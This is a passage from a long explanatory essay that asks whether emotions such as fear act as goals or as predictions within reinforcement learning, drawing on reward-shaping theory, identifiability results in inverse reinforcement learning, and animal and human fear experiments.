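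In a second test, a maze with a single reward, the full agent succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 12% for the standard agent and 55% for one with a novelty bonus. Tiwari describes a third task, in which two keys swap rewards, but gives no results for it. The uses in language models, such as looking something up when confidence is low, are only proposals. Tiwari also defines a measure of the agent's "discomfort", based on how far its internal states are from their set points. Subtracting this measure from the reward would make the agent try to avoid stress, but the training procedure never does this.

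### Anger as a commitment

The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that emotions help people make believable promises and threats. *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (Collins, 2012) explains that guilt can stop someone from cheating when they would benefit from it, and anger can make someone punish a cheat even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Prospect's *Virtue is a grace* describes one of Frank's examples, a farmer whose neighbour lets cattle stray into his wheat. Suppose the cattle do damage worth 1,000 and the neighbour gains 300 from the grazing. A lawsuit would recover the 1,000 but cost 1,500, so suing would leave the farmer 500 worse off than doing nothing. If the neighbour expects the farmer to act sensibly and not sue, he will let the cattle in. If he expects the farmer to sue anyway, he will keep them at home, because he would lose 700 (300 − 1,000) by letting them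 graze.

| Farmer | What happens | Farmer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | The cattle stray and he does nothing | −1,000 |
| Hot-tempered, but the neighbour doesn't know it | The cattle stray and he sues | −1,500 |
| Hot-tempered, and the neighbour knows it | The cattle stay at home | 0 |

The farmer's temper helps him only because the neighbour foresees it, so it has to be visible and hard to fake. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) makes the same point about blushing, which can expose a lie but helps someone who needs to be trusted. Cosmides and Tooby suggest that some facial expressions are involuntary because, on average, our ancestors benefited from showing those emotions.

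This is the hardest case for the predictive reading. Once the wheat is ruined, a farmer who predicts accurately will expect more future reward from not suing. If his anger were only that prediction, it would disappear just when he needed it to carry out his threat to sue, and the neighbour would know this in advance.

One reply is that suing might protect the farmer's reputation. Suing loses 500 now, but if it prevented another 1,000 of damage next year, that would be worth 900 with γ at 0.9. This reply works when the two will meet again or others are watching, but not if the farmer is about to sell the farm and move away. A second reply is that anger makes the farmer overestimate the benefits of punishment. That would make the threat believable, but only if experience never corrected the mistake.

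The component reading accounts for the case more easily. In Frank's 1987 model, people come to have certain tastes because those tastes help with commitment problems. If leaving the damage unpunished felt as bad to the farmer as losing another 600, doing nothing would come to −1,600 and suing to −1,500, so he would sue. Collins's *Emotions* likewise describes anger and guilt as changing the payoffs of a game.

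Anger could also override the calculation. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* describes it as a built-in sequence of retaliation that an attack inevitably triggers, and Cosmides and Tooby suggest that the desire for revenge can suppress concern about the consequences. Only this version is neither a goal nor a prediction. The two versions would lead to different choices if the lawsuit cost 3,000. A farmer with a taste for punishment would give up, since −3,000 is worse than −1,600, but one whose anger overrode the calculation would still sue.

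### One emotion, several parts

These accounts are easier to reconcile if an emotion is a bundle of functions. Pfister and Böhm, in *The multiplicity of emotions*, distinguish four functions that emotions serve in decisions: providing information about pleasure and pain, speeding up choices, focusing attention and creating commitment. Scheutz, in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents*, lists twelve possible roles for feelings and emotions in a machine, including raising alarms, guiding learning, managing goals and controlling memory. The person who hears footsteps at night shows how a single episode of fear might divide up:

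| Part of the fear | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Judging that an attack is likely | Prediction |
| Forgetting about dinner | Interrupt |
| Hearing better and feeling less hungry | Coordination |
| Being ready to run | Action readiness |
| Learning to avoid the street after a single attack | Learning rate |
| Finding the experience unpleasant | Reward or prediction, depending on the theory |

Scheutz notes that simple emotions are typically states that an agent itself wants or does not want, which would make an emotion's unpleasantness part of the agent's objective.

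The claim that an emotion is a set of functions has content only if those functions can occur separately. Otherwise, a sceptic can object that a long enough list will fit any observation. In machines, the functions can occur separately. Tiwari's agent learns faster after a disappointment but has no special readiness to flee, and Scheutz's simulated animals become readier to fight without estimating any rewards. It is less clear how far the functions separate in people. Cosmides and Tooby expect a common signal to switch them on together, whereas constructionists expect the combination to vary from one instance of fear to the next.

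## Can goals and predictions be told apart?

A programmer can find out whether an agent's fear is a goal or a prediction by reading its code. Someone who studies an animal has to infer the answer from its behavior, which often fits both readings. More data will not always help, because some agents with fear in their reward behave exactly like agents that only predict harm.

### Penalties that leave the aim unchanged

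Designers often add rewards to help an agent learn, which is called reward shaping. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how this can go wrong with the example of a bicycle on a short road. The bicycle gets a reward of −1 for every move and 100 for reaching the goal. The designer then adds 3 for each move towards the goal. Riding one step forward and one step back now gives a total reward of (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth forever than by finishing. Randløv and Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998, when their simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

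The remedy is to take the 3 away again whenever the bicycle goes back. A step forward and a step back then cost 2, as they did before the designer interfered. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. Give every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

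F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that this addition leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Whatever potentials the designer picks, the best ways of acting are the same as before. To see why, add up the extra reward for an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with a term in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels with a term in the third, and so on, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. That term depends only on where the agent starts, so it adds the same amount to every plan and cannot change which plan is best. Ng and colleagues also showed that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best plan unchanged in every environment.

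Suppose the potential is −2 beside the dog and 0 everywhere else, and γ is 0.9. Arriving beside the dog adds 0.9 × (−2) − 0 = −1.8, which we can call fear. Leaving adds 0.9 × 0 − (−2) = +2, which we can call relief. The relief comes one step later, so its discounted value at arrival is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which cancels the fear.

If the dog wears a muzzle and the short route saves time worth 1, this agent expects 1 − 1.8 + 1.8 = +1 and walks past. Without the relief, it would expect 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 and take the long way. Fear guides the agent without changing its goal only if later relief fully cancels it. Relief that exceeds the fear would also change the goal, and the agent might seek out frights, much as the bicycle went back and forth.

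Real fear probably doesn't balance this neatly. If the agent waits beside the dog for a step, the formula gives it a reward of 0.9 × (−2) − (−2) = +0.2, which makes up for the delayed relief. A fear that stays unpleasant while the dog is near doesn't fit that pattern. Keramati and Gutkin's reward for reducing a drive comes closer to fitting it. Their reward equals a shaping reward whose potential is the negative of the drive, minus the small penalty for remaining drive that made eating steadily the better plan.

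### The same behaviour from a starting estimate

A designer could also leave the reward unchanged and start the agent with a low estimate of the value of being near dogs. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that the two methods have the same effect on learning. He compared a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but has Φ(s) added to its initial estimates for every action in state s. Given the same experiences, both learners change their estimates by the same amount at every step.

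In the dog example, suppose both agents repeatedly walk away from the dog unharmed, the walk ends there, and the learning rate is 0.5. Their estimates for walking away change like this:

| Safe departures | Fear and relief are rewards | No such rewards, but a starting estimate of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −0.25 |

The gap is always 2 for every action available beside the dog, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Wiewiora showed that if the two agents choose by comparing their estimates, as most agents do, each next action has the same probability in both. Fear is part of the reward in one agent and an innate prediction in the other, but we can't tell from their behaviour which is which.

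The result applies to Q-learning and several related methods. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the result's conditions unrealistically strict, and cites work in which some kinds of shaping provably speed up agents that plan with a model of their environment. The result also does not cover the fixed penalty of 2 for seeing a dog, which no relief offsets. That penalty changes behaviour, so an observer could in principle detect it.

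### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning means working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. The central difficulty, as Kang (2026) explains in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, is that choices show which actions look better than others in the same state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from immediate reward and how much from what the agent expects later. Even with unlimited data on one agent in one environment, an observer can recover the reward only up to a shaping term.

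*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses a counting argument to show how much of the reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The observer sees how often the agent takes each action in each state, but the four frequencies in a state add up to 1, so each state supplies only 3 independent numbers, or 30 in total. That leaves 10 numbers free, one per state, which correspond to the values of the states. The observer can assign any values to the states and still find a reward function that fits the behaviour. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also leaves open the rewards on paths the agent never takes, so if the agent always avoids the dog, the observer can't determine the reward for approaching it.

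Observing the agent under different conditions helps tell them apart. Cao and colleagues prove that if two agents share a reward function but differ enough in their discount factors or their environments, an observer can recover the reward up to a constant. Suppose that any bite comes five steps after the agent sees the dog, and that the expected loss is 2. With γ at 0.9, that loss is worth 1.18 now, so a purely predictive agent gives up a shortcut worth 1. With γ at 0.5, the loss shrinks to 0.06, and the agent takes the shortcut. If seeing the dog itself carried a penalty of 2, the agent would avoid the shortcut at either discount factor, because the penalty would be immediate.

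The muzzle changes the environment, and it separates the readings for a similar reason. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) suggests that a psychologist might watch a mouse in several environments, and shows that a few can be enough to identify the reward, except for its overall scale, if the observer can choose them. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking in advance whether the observations will identify the reward.

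However, these methods generally assume that the observer knows what the agent believes about its environment. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that an inferred reward can partly reflect the agent's beliefs when the model omits part of the agent's situation. Suppose the dog wears a muzzle and the agent hasn't noticed. An observer who sees the muzzle and assumes that the agent does too will conclude that the agent dislikes dogs for their own sake, mistaking an out-of-date prediction for a goal.

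### Four tests

An experimenter can do more than watch. Four interventions should affect the purely predictive agent and the agent with a fixed penalty differently:

| Test | Fear is only a prediction | Fear is part of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Change how bad a bite is, without a new visit to the dog | Fear changes at once, if the agent recalculates | The penalty stays |
| Make bites impossible | Fear fades with experience, or sooner if the agent knows | The penalty stays |
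| Look for relief that matches the fear | Extra frights that end well don't affect choices | Extra frights put the agent off, unless relief repays them |
| Offer to remove the feeling alone | Worthless or harmful | Worth paying for |

Researchers have tried versions of the first two on animals, and have given people opportunities to change how they feel. Each test can mislead.

For the first, suppose the agent is given thick boots that reduce the harm from a bite from 10 to 1. An agent that works out consequences will lower its expected loss from 2 to 0.2 before it leaves the house. But many agents store only a single number for the street, and getting the boots doesn't change it. These agents will keep avoiding the dog until they have walked past it again, even though their fear is only a prediction.

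Removing the outcome should eventually identify such an agent, but it may take a long time. Suppose the dog has stopped biting, the agent's estimate for passing it is still −2, and roadworks force the agent past it every day. Given a choice, the agent will take the shortcut, worth 1, once its estimate rises above −1. This takes 7 safe passages with a learning rate of 0.1 and 69 with a learning rate of 0.01. An experimenter who stopped after 20 passages would see no difference between the slow learner and an agent with a fixed penalty.

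The smallest bribe each agent will accept to walk past would be more informative than a yes-or-no choice. At first, both agents need a little over 1. After 20 safe passages, the slow learner will accept about 0.64, while the agent with the fixed penalty still needs just over 1. This difference appears only because the roadworks give the agents new experience. An agent that is free to stay away learns nothing, so its estimate can remain wrong forever.

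Relief can also be misleading, because both readings allow for it. In the original dog example, a purely predictive agent had a positive prediction error when it got past the dog unbitten. A more useful test is whether the agent would accept an extra fright that changed nothing else. Suppose two routes are equally safe and fast, but one includes a growl that the agent knows is a recording. If the agent prefers the quiet route, that suggests it is avoiding the fright itself.

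The most direct test may be to offer each agent a pill that abolishes fear. When the dog wears a muzzle, the agent with the fixed penalty would give up as much as 1 unit of value to get the pill, because without the penalty it could use the shortcut. When the dog has no muzzle, the purely predictive agent would give up as much as 1 unit to avoid the pill, because without its estimate of danger it would take the shortcut, which is really worth 1 − 2 = −1, instead of the long way, which is worth 0.

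Real pills can affect judgement as well as feeling. A simple learner may also try to escape a feeling that is only a prediction. If an agent identifies its state by what it sees, shutting its eyes takes it from "beside a dog" to "darkness", which has a higher stored value. It may therefore learn to shut its eyes, and stop only when it discovers that bites also happen in the dark. So an attempt to escape a feeling does not prove that the feeling is part of the objective.

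Combining tests is therefore safer than relying on one. If an animal still avoids something after hundreds of harmless encounters, and will also give something up to be rid of the fear, its behaviour is hard to explain as the result of an outdated prediction. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) provides a general framework for the same idea in machine learning, where combining different sources of data can remove some of the ambiguity about a reward.

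### When a different goal works better

These tests concern the individual's objective. A penalty that passes all of them may still be a rough prediction at the level of evolution or a designer, as the taste for sweetness is. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg call their search for the reward function with the highest expected fitness the optimal reward problem:

r\* = the reward function r that maximises E[F(h)]

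Here F is the fitness function, or a designer's score, and h is the life of an agent that learns from r. Rewarding the agent for exactly what F measures can work badly, even though it is the obvious choice.

Singh and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two, and the bird can't see it from a distance. F is the number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps. They considered rewards that combine eating with novelty, where novelty means taking an action the bird hasn't taken recently in that place.

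| The bird is rewarded for | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and novelty (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating does worse than one that moves at random. Its model of the world has no record of where it has just looked, so it keeps expecting worms where it once found them and gets stuck. Rewarding it for novelty as well makes it search the corridors systematically. Potential-based shaping could not have fixed this problem, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged and its effects fade as the agent learns, while the bird needs to keep exploring all its life.

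An earlier experiment in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) is closer to emotion. An agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. The designer's score counts only the time the agent spends not hungry, but the agent can't eat while it is thirsty. Of 3,240 reward functions, every one that beat the best hunger-only reward also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. Some reward functions made not being thirsty so attractive that the agent hardly ate.

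This agent treats thirst as bad in itself, so telling it that water does not count towards the score would change nothing. The designer uses the penalty for thirst as a heuristic, in place of a prediction that a thirsty agent will soon be unable to eat. The worlds in both experiments are tiny, and the researchers found the rewards by searching through many candidates. The experiments show only that building in a different goal can help, not that evolution did this with fear.

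### Can a prediction become a goal?

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that a motive can outlive the need that produced it, an idea he called functional autonomy. One of his examples is a sailor who came to love the sea while earning a living on it, and who still longs for it after becoming a wealthy banker.

Like the miser's interest in money, the sailor's longing for the sea could be an old prediction that was never corrected. Or the sea may always have offered him other rewards, such as excitement. In either case, his goal would not have changed. If he still longed for the sea after years of dull, unprofitable sailing, that would be better evidence of a new goal.

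A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can't produce that change, because it revises its value estimates but not the reward function. *Evidentialism about Reward* (De Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes a further problem. People seem to acquire new ultimate goals by learning, but learning needs a standard of success, and an ultimate goal is supposed to be that standard. The new goal could instead come from a process that has no goal, such as repeated association, or from outside, as when developers retrain a conversational system on new human judgements. So this problem doesn't rule out functional autonomy, but anyone who believes in it needs to explain how the reward changes.

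### Is reward a goal or a teaching signal?

A Q-learning agent uses only its value estimates to choose actions, and reward affects it only by changing those estimates. In that sense reward is a teaching signal. An agent that plans ahead by predicting its future rewards treats them more like goals. Both readings of emotion assume that reward is what an agent is trying to get, which fits the planning agent better than the Q-learning agent.

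Philosophers have a similar dispute about desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2025) describes Homer, who loved a particular chocolate bar as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth watering, and finds it too sweet. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder identify desires with what the brain's reward system treats as a reward when it arrives, so on their theory Homer didn't desire the bar. They could say that he wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Pober identifies desires with what the system predicts will be rewarding, so on his theory Homer did desire the bar.

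The difference matters in addiction, where the system consistently predicts more reward from a drug than the drug delivers. Arpaly and Schroeder treat the craving as a faulty prediction, not as one of the addict's intrinsic desires. Pober classes desires with predictions, so on Pober's view, calling the craving a prediction doesn't show that it isn't a desire. What someone "wants" in everyday speech may therefore correspond to either r or V.

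De Font-Reaulx separates the teaching signal from the goal. He proposes that the mind tries to maximise a quantity he calls basic value, which it can't observe directly. Pleasure and pain are evidence about this quantity, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. Such an agent has no reason to produce pleasure artificially, since that would be like creating an optical illusion to mislead itself. It can also correct its estimates by reasoning, as when someone reads that a doughnut contains 600 calories and wants it less. But if the signals are systematically misleading, as sweetness is about health, an agent that learns from them alone will estimate basic value wrongly.

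If de Font-Reaulx is right, an emotion could take the place of r in the learning rule without being a goal, and evidence that a feeling acts as a reward would not be enough to support the component reading. But his theory has trouble explaining why people take painkillers. After a dentist has finished, the patient knows that the remaining pain gives no new information about their teeth, and still wants it to stop. De Font-Reaulx could reply that the pain keeps lowering the patient's estimate, just as some illusions persist even when we know about them. But many more people would pay to get rid of harmless pain than to get rid of a harmless optical illusion.

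## Which emotional responses are innate and which are learned?

Researchers know more about the origins of fear than those of any other emotion, partly because freezing, fleeing and hiding are easy to measure in animals. Some of these defences need no training, while others depend on experience. Monkeys learn to fear some things far more readily than others.

### Defences that need no training

*Large-scale forward genetics screening identifies Trpa1 as a chemosensor* lists three marks of an innate behaviour: animals raised alone can perform it the first time they meet the trigger, all members of the species perform it the same way, and offspring inherit it genetically.

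Yilmaz and Meister (2013), in *Rapid Innate Defensive Responses of Mice to Looming Visual Stimuli*, tested mice in a box with a screen for a ceiling and a nest in one corner. A dark disc appeared overhead and grew to ten times its width in a quarter of a second, much as a diving hawk would appear to grow. Most of the ten mice ran to the nest, and the others froze. Three started running before the disc reached its full size. No mouse ran within a second when the disc was white, when it shrank, or when it darkened without growing. A disc shown below the floor had no effect.

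The mice had never seen the disc before, so the response has the first mark of an innate behaviour, but it has the second only roughly. Yilmaz and Meister moved their laboratory during the study and found that mice housed at Harvard always fled, while some of those housed at Caltech froze. They suspect that living conditions caused the difference. The response also depends on the direction of the threat. In *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse*, mice escaped in 42 of 56 trials when the disc loomed overhead, but in only 36 of 68 when it loomed from the side.

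Innate responses need not be present at birth. *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice* reports that 11 of 12 mice aged 16 days, whose eyes had opened a few days earlier, did not flee from a looming disc. Children show pride and shame later than fear and happiness, but Niedenthal and colleagues point out that this delay does not show whether pride and shame are learned.

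Smells can also trigger defensive behaviour without training. Rosen, Asok and Chakraborty (2015), in *The smell of fear*, review experiments in which mice and rats with no experience of foxes froze when they smelled a single compound from fox faeces. Laboratory rodents that have never met a cat also respond defensively to cat odour. According to *Olfactory instruction for fear*, they also show fear when they return to the place where they smelled it.

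An inherited estimate could also explain this last finding, which looks like evidence for the component reading because the animal learns to fear a place from a harmless smell, as it would from a bite. Suppose a rat is born with a value of −5 for cat odour and gives the place a value of 0. With the discount factor γ at 0.9, its first sniff produces a prediction error of 0 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, so the value of the place falls even though the rat has received no penalty.

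### Learning to fear a tone

Rats have to learn to fear a tone. In the standard experiment on Pavlovian threat conditioning, researchers play a tone and then shock the rat's feet. After a few pairings, the rat freezes at the tone alone. If the tone then sounds many times without a shock, the freezing fades, but it often comes back after a delay or in a different room. The rat seems to have learned when the tone is safe, without forgetting that it once signalled a shock.

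Fear conditioning in rats is probably the best animal evidence for the view that emotions are predictions. The pain of the shock needs no learning and works like a negative reward, while the response to the tone depends on what the rat has learned the tone predicts. Freezing itself is innate, however, and the rat learns only when to do it.

### Snakes, flowers and preparedness

Monkeys raised in the wild fear snakes, but most raised in laboratories do not. Laboratory-raised monkeys can learn the fear by watching another monkey react fearfully to snakes. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) tested whether they would learn to fear flowers just as easily.

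They filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake. They then edited the film so that one version showed the monkeys reacting to a smaller toy snake and another showed the same reactions to artificial flowers. Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one version in 12 sessions. Before and after these sessions, each monkey had to reach over the actual toy snake or artificial flowers to get food, and the researchers recorded how long it hesitated and how often it grimaced, clutched the cage or showed other signs of distress.

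Neither group was afraid at first. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake film hesitated much longer and showed more distress, while the flower-film group reached for the food as quickly as before. In a second experiment, 20 other monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit. In earlier work by the same researchers, monkeys had learned about equally fast whether snakes or flowers signalled food, so the flowers were not simply harder to learn about.

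The monkeys seem to have inherited something like a high learning rate for certain dangers, rather than a penalty for seeing snakes or a low estimate of their value. Either of those should have made them hesitate from the start. Suppose the monkeys on film convey that an object has a value of −10, and each session counts as one lesson. With a learning rate of 0.5 for snakes and 0.01 for flowers, a monkey that starts at 0 will value snakes at −10.0 and flowers at −1.1 after 12 sessions. Enough further sessions would make it fear flowers too.

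The psychologist Martin Seligman had proposed such a readiness, called preparedness, in 1971 to explain why phobias of snakes are more common than phobias of guns. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) developed the idea into a theory of an evolved fear module, a brain system that responds automatically to ancient dangers and is largely beyond conscious control.

The evidence from people is weaker. In the usual experiment, some volunteers get a mild shock when they see pictures of snakes or spiders, and others when they see pictures of flowers or mushrooms. The researchers then stop the shocks and measure how slowly the volunteers' sweating response to the pictures fades. In a 2018 review, Åhs and colleagues found that the response faded significantly more slowly for snakes and spiders in only 10 of 27 tests, and they concluded that the effect replicates poorly.

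Del Giudice replied in *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness* that counting successes is unfair when studies are small. Leaving out studies by the group that first reported the effect, he estimated that the effect explains only about 1% of the relevant variation. A typical study, with 54 participants, would then have a 27% to 54% chance of detecting it. Selective publication alone would also not easily explain how the significant results were distributed. Del Giudice thinks the effect is probably real but may be too weak to explain phobias, and he calls the evidence "far from conclusive".

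*Understanding animal fears* offers a rival explanation, that people fear animals they consider unpredictable and uncontrollable. It reports that perceived unpredictability accounts for 98% of the differences in how much people fear various animals, and perceived uncontrollability for 94%. But fear might itself make an animal seem unpredictable, and this theory doesn't easily explain why monkeys learned to fear motionless toys. Cook and Mineka admit that their evolutionary explanation also has gaps, since there is little direct evidence that crocodiles preyed on the ancestors of rhesus monkeys, and a fear of crocodiles might be an extension of a readiness to fear snakes.

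*Itsy Bitsy Spider…* found that pictures of spiders and snakes increased arousal, measured by pupil width, in infants, who have had less time than adults to learn such responses. This suggests an early sensitivity to these animals, but it does not show that the infants were afraid, because pupils also widen with interest.

### Is a defence the same as fear?

All these experiments measure behaviour or bodily responses. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that we inherited a "defensive survival circuit" from other mammals, rather than a fear circuit. This circuit detects threats and starts protective responses. In his view, fear is a product of thinking and depends on the cortex. The feeling is much more recent than the ability to detect danger, which may be as old as life.

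*Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"* traces the confusion partly to vocabulary. Many researchers who studied these circuits used "fear" to mean only a physiological state, but used it in its everyday sense when they discussed anxiety in patients. The public came to think of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, as the place where feelings of fear arise. Jaak Panksepp disagreed with LeDoux and thought the same ancient circuits produce both the behaviour and the feeling in rats and people.

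The dispute matters most for the component reading. If that reading means that animals avoid a feeling, then a mouse running from a disc is evidence for it only if the mouse feels something. The predictive reading does not require a feeling. Panksepp found that animals try to escape stimulation of these circuits, which suggests that the state is punishing, but LeDoux could accept this and still deny that the animals feel fear.

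### Stored values and current worth

Like the thick boots in the dog example, outcome devaluation tests whether an animal recalculates what a cue is worth or relies on a stored value. A rat learns to press a lever for sugar, and researchers then make it ill after it eats sugar somewhere else. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing delivers nothing, so it can't learn the sugar's new value there. After moderate training, most rats press less than they would have without the illness. After long training, they often keep pressing, even though they would no longer eat the sugar.

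The first rats seem to recalculate the value of pressing, while the others seem to use an old value, so continuing to press does not by itself show that pressing has become a goal.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested the opposite change by making a bad outcome good. Whenever a certain metal lever slid into the cage, a tube squirted water three times as salty as the sea into the mouths of 12 rats, so they could not refuse it. A different lever signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats backed away from the salt lever and nibbled the sugar lever.

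The researchers then injected drugs that made the rats crave salt, a state the animals had never experienced. The next day, the salt lever appeared without any salt. The rats approached it the first time it appeared that day, sniffing and gnawing it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the other two levers did not increase. When their salt levels had returned to normal, the rats lost most of their interest in the salt lever.

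Robinson and Berridge argue that this contradicts models in which a cue's appeal comes only from past rewards. Every earlier experience with the lever had been bad, so an agent with only a stored value would have avoided it until it had tasted the salt again. Their formula for the change adds the natural logarithm of a factor, κ, to the learned value. If the learned value is −2 and κ is 1, the cue is worth −2 + 0 = −2. If the new bodily state raises κ to 100, it is worth −2 + 4.6 = +2.6.

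The formula does not explain why κ should rise only for the salt lever. As they acknowledge, that requires the rats to remember that the lever signals a salty taste, not just something unpleasant. That memory also makes the result compatible with the predictive reading. Keramati and Gutkin propose that reward is a reduction in need. If so, salt becomes rewarding when the body lacks it, and a rat that expects salt can recalculate the lever's value. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies a model of this type to salt appetite.

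On this interpretation, the attraction is partly innate and partly learned. The rats had to learn that the lever signalled salt, but they had never had a chance to learn that salt is good for a body that lacks it, so that part of the objective was probably innate. The recalculation has limits. Robinson and Berridge cite earlier experiments in which salt-deprived rats had to taste salt in their new state before they would perform an action that had previously earned it.

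A third group of experiments separates predicting a reward from being drawn to the thing that predicts it. In *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (Flagel, Clark and colleagues, 2011), a lever appeared for eight seconds and then food arrived in a tray, whatever the rat did. The researchers had bred two lines of rats for 20 generations to differ in how actively they explored new places. The active explorers, called sign-trackers, went to the lever, while the others, called goal-trackers, went to the tray and waited.

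Both groups learned at the same rate, so the lever was an equally good predictor for both. But when the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear, but no food, the sign-trackers worked harder for it. In sign-trackers, dopamine release shifted from the food to the lever over six sessions, as it should if dopamine signals prediction errors. It did not shift in goal-trackers, although they had learned just as well.

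Flagel and colleagues then gave rats a drug that blocks dopamine during seven training sessions, and tested them without it in the eighth. The goal-trackers had learned normally, but the sign-trackers had not. A later study, *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes*, found that goal-tracking also depends on one type of dopamine receptor, so the contrast is less sharp than it first appeared.

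Reinforcement learning could explain a sign-tracker's interest in the lever without a new goal. A standard agent would also work to make the lever appear if the lever had a high value, because moving to a better state produces a positive prediction error. But the simple predictive account does not explain why two animals that both expect food differ in how much they want the lever that signals it. One answer is that sign-trackers attach a stored value to the lever, while goal-trackers mainly learn where and when the food will come.

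The result in the title of *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* fits this answer, since a stored value would not change when the food loses its appeal. But *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model* notes that a later study disputes that result. The salt experiment is also hard to reconcile with this answer, because the rats' attraction to the lever changed immediately, including in rats that an earlier test had classed as goal-trackers. Perhaps a change in bodily need alters a cue's appeal more directly than a learned dislike of the food does.

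### Do human emotions have fixed signatures?

Researchers cannot raise children who never experience anger or sadness, so they have looked for indirect evidence. If each emotion evolved as an innate response, as basic emotion theorists hold, it might have its own pattern in the body, brain and face.

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) combined 202 studies that induced emotions in adults and measured bodily responses such as heart rate and sweating. Emotions changed these measures, but the average pattern for one emotion did not clearly differ from the pattern for another. The results also varied considerably within each emotion, and the method of inducing it, such as films or imagination, explained little of that variation.

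*The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012) compared imaging studies and found little evidence that any emotion has its own brain region. The same regions were active during several emotions and during non-emotional mental activities. The amygdala, for example, is active in many emotional states besides fear.

Basic emotion theorists reply that researchers should look for emotions in patterns across the whole brain, not in single regions. *The Universality of Emotion* (Irish, 2025) describes how these theorists made that shift. A 2010 analysis by Vytal and Hamann found a characteristic pattern for each basic emotion it examined. In 2016, Saarimäki and colleagues trained software to distinguish six emotions in brain scans, and it also worked across different people and different ways of inducing the emotions.

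Constructionists can accept these results. Guessing among six emotions would be right about 17% of the time, so software can do much better than chance and still make many mistakes. The pattern it uses for fear is a statistical summary that may not appear in full in any single case. Whole-brain patterns are good evidence that emotions differ on average, but weak evidence that each has a fixed circuit.

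The argument about faces is similar. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face alone. People also scowl when concentrating. Basic emotion theorists point out that people in many cultures match faces to emotions well above chance, and that they never expected every instance of an emotion to produce the full expression.

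Cowen, Keltner and colleagues studied a much larger sample in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021). They used a neural network to identify 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, and compared them with the context, such as a wedding or a sports event. The links between expressions and contexts were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is strong evidence that people everywhere use their faces in similar ways, but the videos do not show what anyone felt. The network learned its categories from English-speaking raters in India, so the results may reflect those raters' concepts rather than those of the people filmed.

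Even a perfect signature of an emotion would not show whether the emotion is innate or learned, since people everywhere might learn similar emotions, much as toddlers learn to walk in similar ways.

Comparing people with mice helps somewhat to separate innate responses from learned ones, because mice do not share human culture. Kauvar and colleagues (2025) ran the air-puff experiment, which divided the experts in The Transmitter, on mice and neurosurgical patients. In both species, the anaesthetic ketamine reduced the slower, widespread brain response and the emotional behaviour that went with it, but left the initial sensory burst intact. The most likely explanation is that both species inherited this response from a common ancestor. However, the experiment tested a general reaction to something unpleasant, so it does not show that mice and people share separate circuits for anger, fear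 and sadness.

### Built in, but as what?

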